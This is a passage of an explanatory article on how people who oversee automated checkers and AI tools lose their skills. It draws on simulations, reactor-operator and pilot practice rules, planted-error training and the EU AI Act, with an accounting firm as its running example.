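The reviewers' skill and the checker each contribute to d′ squared, but extra evidence improves detection less when there is already plenty of it. With the best of the three checkers in the model, reviewers with very little skill and the checker together detect 99.3% of errors, and highly skilled reviewers would raise that only to about 99.9%. With the weakest checker, the same difference in skill raises detection from about 53% to 86.8%. Practice costs money because people who check by hand work more slowly. The organisation with the best checker therefore gains little from practice on an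 ordinary day, and cuts it.

Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differed only in their checkers. Each had a working checker for a long time and then lost it.

| Checker | Routine practice kept | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | All | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
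| Best | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

On an ordinary day, the less skilled an organisation's reviewers are, the better its results. When the best checker fails, the reviewers behind it detect 21.5% of errors, not far above the 12.6% that untrained people would detect. They recover most of the difference within ten periods because the organisation starts retraining at once, but the errors they miss in the meantime still get through.

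The managers in the model let skill decline even though they foresee the loss and bear all the harm from missed errors. Over the long run, including interruptions, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During interruptions alone, however, the organisation with the best checker misses more errors, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. An organisation that bore only 30% of the harm would keep even less skill. With the middle checker, its reviewers would detect 23% of errors when the checker first failed, compared with 50% if it bore all the harm.

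These numbers are also simulated. They depend on assumptions, such as that people lose 15% of their skill in each period without practice or training, and that the checker is out of action a fifth of the time, usually for long spells. If people lost skill more slowly, the reserve would be larger. The result also requires that a better checker make human skill less valuable while the checker is working. Some tools make human skill more valuable because they produce findings that only an expert can interpret, and a better tool of that kind would be a reason to keep more skill.

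The model has not yet been tested empirically, and it assumes that managers know how skilled their reviewers are. Real managers often don't, for the reasons above, so they might cut practice further than they intended or keep paying for practice that no longer teaches anything.

### When the other loss is harder to see

Lost task competence can stay hidden too. If the accountant's software never goes down, she will never have to close the books by hand, and the firm won't find out that she can't. Even an industry that worries about the problem may not measure it. Gan and Gan report that the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator could not easily determine how often pilots did so and had no process for ensuring that they stayed proficient.

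A loss of supervisory competence can also show quickly if the missed errors have prompt and visible consequences. Suppose the software also runs a client's payroll, and the accountant approves the payments. If she misses an error that leaves forty people unpaid, the client will call the next morning. Within a few months the firm would have a fairly complete count of the payroll errors she had missed and could see whether the number was rising. The client won't call about the misbooked loan payment, because the profit looks only slightly low and they have no reason to question it. They may even be pleased with the smaller tax bill.

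## How can both kinds of competence be kept?

The accountant can keep her task competence by closing some books by hand. To keep her supervisory competence, she also needs to practise finding errors in the software's reports and to find out which errors she missed. American rules require reactor operators and airline pilots to practise their jobs regularly. There are many proposals for keeping supervisory competence but few tests of them, and most of those tests lasted a single session.

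Some measures, such as regular breaks, don't build any ability. They help people use the ability they have.

| Measure | What it mainly protects | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Regular work without the system | Task competence, and the part of supervisory competence that comes from doing the work | Pilots who have flown recently do better by hand, but the studies are observational |
| Simulated failures | Either competence, depending on the exercise | Good results for specific clinical skills |
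| Planted errors, with feedback | Supervisory competence and attention | Quick improvement in some experiments, none in others |
| A judgement before the AI's answer | Independent thinking at that moment | Less over-reliance at the time, no clear lasting effect |
| Breaks, rotation and lighter workloads | Attention | Mostly older research on monitoring and fatigue |

### Rules that require practice

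Operators at American nuclear power plants must work regularly in the control room to remain eligible to work there. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses* requires them to do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. Those who fall short must work 40 hours under the direction of a qualified operator before returning to the job, including a complete tour of the plant and all the procedures for handing over between shifts.

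Hours on shift keep operators familiar with the plant, but a quiet shift gives them little practice at dealing with faults. According to Gan and Gan, the rules also require operators to take an operating test every year and to practise responding to specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

The rules may soon change. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026), a set of slides from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, listed the operator rules among those the commission was revising. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), the commission proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff in September. The main changes listed in that article do not include a change to the minimum number of shifts.

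Airline pilots have a lighter requirement. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* section bars anyone from serving as a required pilot on an American airline unless they have made three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft, or in an approved simulator, in the previous 90 days. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* explains that pilots who miss the deadline must requalify under a check airman, a pilot authorised to test others. They must handle an engine failure at the speed beyond which it is too late to abandon the takeoff, and fly an instrument approach to the lowest limits allowed.

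The three takeoffs and landings required by the 90-day rule mostly exercise the skills that pilots seem to keep best. The airline pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested handled the controls fairly well but lost track of where they were when they had to navigate without the flight computer. A pilot could satisfy the rule for years without practising that kind of navigation. Gan and Gan cite a review by Arthur and colleagues which found that people lose unused skills faster in cognitive tasks than in physical ones. If that holds for flying, the rule requires the least practice in the skills that pilots lose fastest.

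Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flying predicted their performance better than total experience or time since flight school. But Haslbeck and Hoermann did not assign pilots to fly more or less, so other differences between the pilots might explain the result. For example, long-haul pilots make fewer landings than short-haul pilots and may differ from them in other ways.

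### Advice that nobody measured

In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, encouraged them to include hand flying beyond takeoffs and landings, both in ordinary flights and in training. It had seen an increase in manual handling errors. A working group of government and industry experts made a similar recommendation later that year.

This was advice, and the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found in 2016 that the FAA could not easily tell how often pilots followed it. Without a record of practice, nobody could tell whether pilots had ignored the advice or whether it had failed.

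The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, calls for "structured practice without the system" for office workers who use AI, and compares it with pilots who must regularly fly without the autopilot. The comparison overstates the American case, where regular manual flying is FAA advice rather than a requirement. An accounting firm that copied this advice would tell its staff to close a set of books without AI now and then. If it followed the reactor rules instead, it would set a minimum amount of practice, record who met it and test the results.

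### Practice at finding errors

Closing books by hand doesn't teach the accountant how the software fails. Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules to checking. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of checking without automated help and take a regular test on cases with known answers. Anyone who fell below the minimum would work under supervision before reviewing alone again. The organisation would base the minimum on the share of errors it needs people to catch, not on a number of hours.

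Seeded errors can supply the test cases, and they can also train reviewers who are told afterwards what they missed. The evidence for such feedback is mixed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers fixed nearly twice the share of silent defects after seeing their results on the first three tasks. But in Kessel and Wickens' experiment, the students who only monitored got no better over three days, despite feedback on every trial. The programmers may have already had the knowledge and needed a reason to use it, while the students had never learned to steer.

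Training on a few kinds of error may also improve performance on those kinds alone. When Becker and colleagues planted one of two rare letters, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. The firm should therefore vary the errors it plants and add new kinds as it discovers them. If a lender's statement reveals a misbooked payment, the firm can plant a similar mistake in the next test. It must also remove every planted error before a report reaches a client.

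Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an employer respond to a missed planted error by giving the reviewer a break, a different task or retraining. These remedies suit different problems. If the accountant finds the mistake once somebody tells her the report contains one, she needs a break or fewer reports. If she still can't find it with the full ledger and plenty of time, she needs training.

Simulation lets people practise failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Gan and Gan cite a review by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that in medical education, simulation with deliberate practice produced better results for specific skills than traditional clinical training. Gan and Gan add that an organisation still has to check whether the exercises cover the range of cases people meet in ordinary work. People also can't simulate faults they don't know about, as Bainbridge pointed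 out in 1983.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend teaching people what kinds of error to expect from an AI system and how to tell fluent output from correct output. That could give the accountant the knowledge she lacks, but teaching alone probably won't make her use it, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

### Asking for a judgement first

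An interface can prompt people for their own answer before it shows them the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues call this *pre-commitment*. It is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It also leaves a record of how often the person and the AI disagreed.

Buçinca and colleagues, whom Gan and Gan cite, found in 2021 that interfaces that make people think before accepting AI advice can reduce over-reliance. But people may like such systems less, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. If a firm lets staff choose their own tools, they may choose the ones that do least to prevent over-reliance.

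It is less clear that pre-commitment preserves any skill. In Trattner's experiment, people who had judged claims before seeing the AI's verdict did not perform clearly better or worse on the delayed test than people who had seen the verdict first.

The method suits a scan or a job application, where a person can form a view in a few minutes. It suits a set of accounts less well, because the accountant would have to prepare the report herself to have her own answer. She could instead write down roughly what profit she expects before she opens the report. A figure several thousand too low might then stand out.

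Every extra question takes time, and people stop thinking about questions they see too often. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose interrupting people only for important or uncertain tasks. This should reduce fatigue, but it depends on the system detecting when it is uncertain. Software that wrongly books a loan payment as an expense may classify the entry as routine, so the accountant would get no prompt to check a report that needed it. Asking for a full check on a few randomly chosen reports would help catch such errors.

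Interfaces can also make checking less dull, but only up to a point. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor had to comment on at least five of the assistant's conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference.

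The researchers then added a filter to the interface that let tutors choose which conversations to read, which made the work more stimulating. The tutors also liked a new way of sharing conversations with one another. They still doubted that their comments mattered, with some reason, since the researchers used the comments to update the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that interface design cannot fix this. They studied how the work felt and did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. Still, a reviewer who never hears what happened to her corrections has less reason to look carefully and loses a chance to learn which of them were right.

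### Organising the work around the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures, some for companies that build AI agents and some for organisations that use them. They want developers to let people decide whether to see the AI's output, to ask people at important moments what evidence would change their minds, and to group related actions for review together. They want employers to schedule breaks, rotate people between assisted and unassisted work, and have them regularly do their underlying task without AI. They also want employers to drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking and to avoid assigning people to oversee work they would benefit from approving.

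The paper makes an argument and lists ideas, but does not test them. Some come from earlier research, while others are new, such as tracking whether a reviewer still asks for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures. One persuasive reason they give is that breaks, rotations, audits and planted errors do not depend on the reviewer noticing that her judgement has slipped. People are poor judges of how well they check, so a measure that relies on them to report when they need help will probably come too late.

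Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to monitoring reviewers. Records of how long someone spends on each report are a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use them to judge performance. Once that happens, reviewers will aim for longer recorded times. An accountant who knows that short reviews look bad can leave the report open while she does something else.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions and the person has to follow a plan with many steps as it unfolds. This explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't establish how much skill people will lose over the years, so the objection could still be partly right. A firm can test its reviewers now to find out whether they are adapting.

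### What AI developers say about reliance

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system that assigns tasks should "perhaps occasionally introduce minor inefficiencies" by giving people some tasks it would otherwise give to an AI, so that they keep the skill to do them and to judge the results. The paper also suggests asking experts to explain their judgements in detail or to list in advance how a plan might fail.

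Tomašev and colleagues want junior staff to do more than watch an agent work. They propose a system that tracks what each person can do and chooses tasks slightly beyond that. An agent might provide a template at first, then gradually withdraw its help. At the accounting firm, the graduate could close a simple set of books with the software's outline beside him, then a harder set without it. This addresses never-skilling, and it fits the finding that students who had steered became better monitors than those who had only watched. However, the paper is a research proposal, not a policy that Google's assistants follow, and it reports no trial of the idea.

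Under Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, reliance on the assistant is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in how to write it, and the assistant can simply provide it. But if the person has said they want to improve their abilities, the assistant should take that into account.

That seems a sensible rule for an individual, but it may not protect a firm. The accountant might be happy, on reflection, never to work out another depreciation schedule, but her employer may need her to keep the knowledge because nobody else can check the software. An assistant that sees only her request cannot know this, so the employer has to decide which work its staff should keep doing themselves.

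### Why retraining after a failure comes too late

A firm might prefer to let its reviewers' skills fade and to retrain them if the automated checker ever fails. Gan and Gan use a simple calculation to show what goes wrong. Suppose that catching enough errors without the checker takes a skill level of 1, that people lose 10% of their skill each period, and that training started when the checker fails has no effect until four periods later. Reviewers who begin at exactly 1 will have these levels in the meantime:

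1.000 → 0.900 → 0.810 → 0.729

They meet the requirement in the first period and miss it in the next three. To have a level of 1 left in the fourth period, they must begin with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372. In general,

skill needed at the start = skill required ÷ q^(L − 1)

where q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before new training takes effect.

Skill here is again the part of d′ squared that comes from training. If the trained reviewers in the earlier example started with their skill of 2.46, the share of errors they catch would fall from half to about 41% by the fourth period. To still catch half by then, they would have to start with a skill of about 3.37, which would let them catch about 60% at first.

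The calculation assumes that the firm notices the failure at once. If the checker fails silently and training starts two periods late, the wait grows from four periods to six, and the starting level has to be 1 ÷ 0.9⁵, or about 1.69. The same delay occurs when the reviewers' own skill has faded unnoticed.

The 10% and the four periods are invented. A firm could need a smaller reserve if checking by hand during the outage keeps people in practice, if the outage ends early, or if trained staff are already due to arrive. A firm that trains a few reviewers every quarter can therefore manage with less spare skill than one that waits for a failure before training anyone. But training that begins after the failure cannot improve the reviews people have already done.

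### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Faas and colleagues note that these may include AI used to grade students. The accountant's bookkeeping software would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires developers to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes being able to spot anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or disregard the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

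Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers are to stay competent once the AI does the routine work, or how anyone should check that they could manage while an automated component is out of action. Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary competence, which arguably means they must keep it. But the Act sets no minimum number of shifts or annual test like those for reactor operators, so an organisation could appoint a competent overseer and never find out that she had lost her competence.

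The World Economic Forum article makes a similar criticism and proposes that the rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system. That would be an improvement if people also had to show that they know when to override it, since anyone can press the button. But the article goes too far in treating people who can no longer do the work unaided as unable to oversee it, because some checks don't require that ability.

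The 2024 Act set most of the high-risk duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as grading and recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Organisations should check the current text for the date that applies to them.

### Skills that a firm can let go

Keeping people in practice takes time, and some skills aren't worth that time. Few accountants need to add long columns of figures in their heads now that they have calculators. Gan and Gan likewise see no general reason to maximise the share of work that people do.

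Whether a firm can drop a skill depends partly on what else the skill supports. Pilots who practise navigating with paper charts, for example, may also get better at keeping track of where they are, which they need to notice a flight computer taking them the wrong way. If an airline decides that pilots no longer need charts because the aircraft carries a reliable backup, it would have to preserve that awareness in some other way. Similarly, the accountant can probably forget how to calculate depreciation if a separate program can recompute it, but she still needs to know that a client should have an electricity bill in December.

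Keeping a reserve of skill may also cost little compared with what a good checker saves. Gan and Gan report a simulation in which an organisation's costs per period, including the harm from missed errors, were 1.835 with the weakest of three checkers, 1.203 with the middle one and 0.701 with the best. Requiring the organisation with the best checker to keep enough skill to catch at least half of the errors during any outage added 0.106, or about 15%, which still left its total far below that of the organisation with the middle checker. The model's costs are assumed, so a real firm would have to calculate its own.

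A second automated checker can replace some human skill. To catch 90% of errors without their usual checker, the reviewers in the earlier example would need trained skill of 8.31 instead of 2.46. If a second checker that contributes 6.25 keeps working during the outage, they need only 2.06, which is less than they already have.

This works only if the second checker makes different mistakes from the first and doesn't fail at the same time. Shi and colleagues found that AI models often share errors. A program that compares loan balances with the lenders' own records would be safer than another AI system reading the same ledger, although the program would catch only the errors it was built to find.

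Pausing the work needs even less skill, if the work can wait. The firm could hold back its monthly reports for a week while somebody repairs the software, but it couldn't delay a client's payroll, and a pilot can't pause during a landing. Pausing also doesn't protect against a silent defect, because someone has to notice the failure first.

Reviewers can also catch more errors by sending back more reports. If they send back 20% of correct reports instead of 5%, the share of errors they catch can rise from 50% to about 79% with no extra skill. An accountant who reviews 500 reports a year, five of them wrong, would catch between one and two more errors but send back about 99 correct reports instead of 25, or roughly 50 more for each additional error caught. That could be worthwhile if a missed error is very expensive, but someone at the firm then has to work out which of the rejected reports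 were correct.
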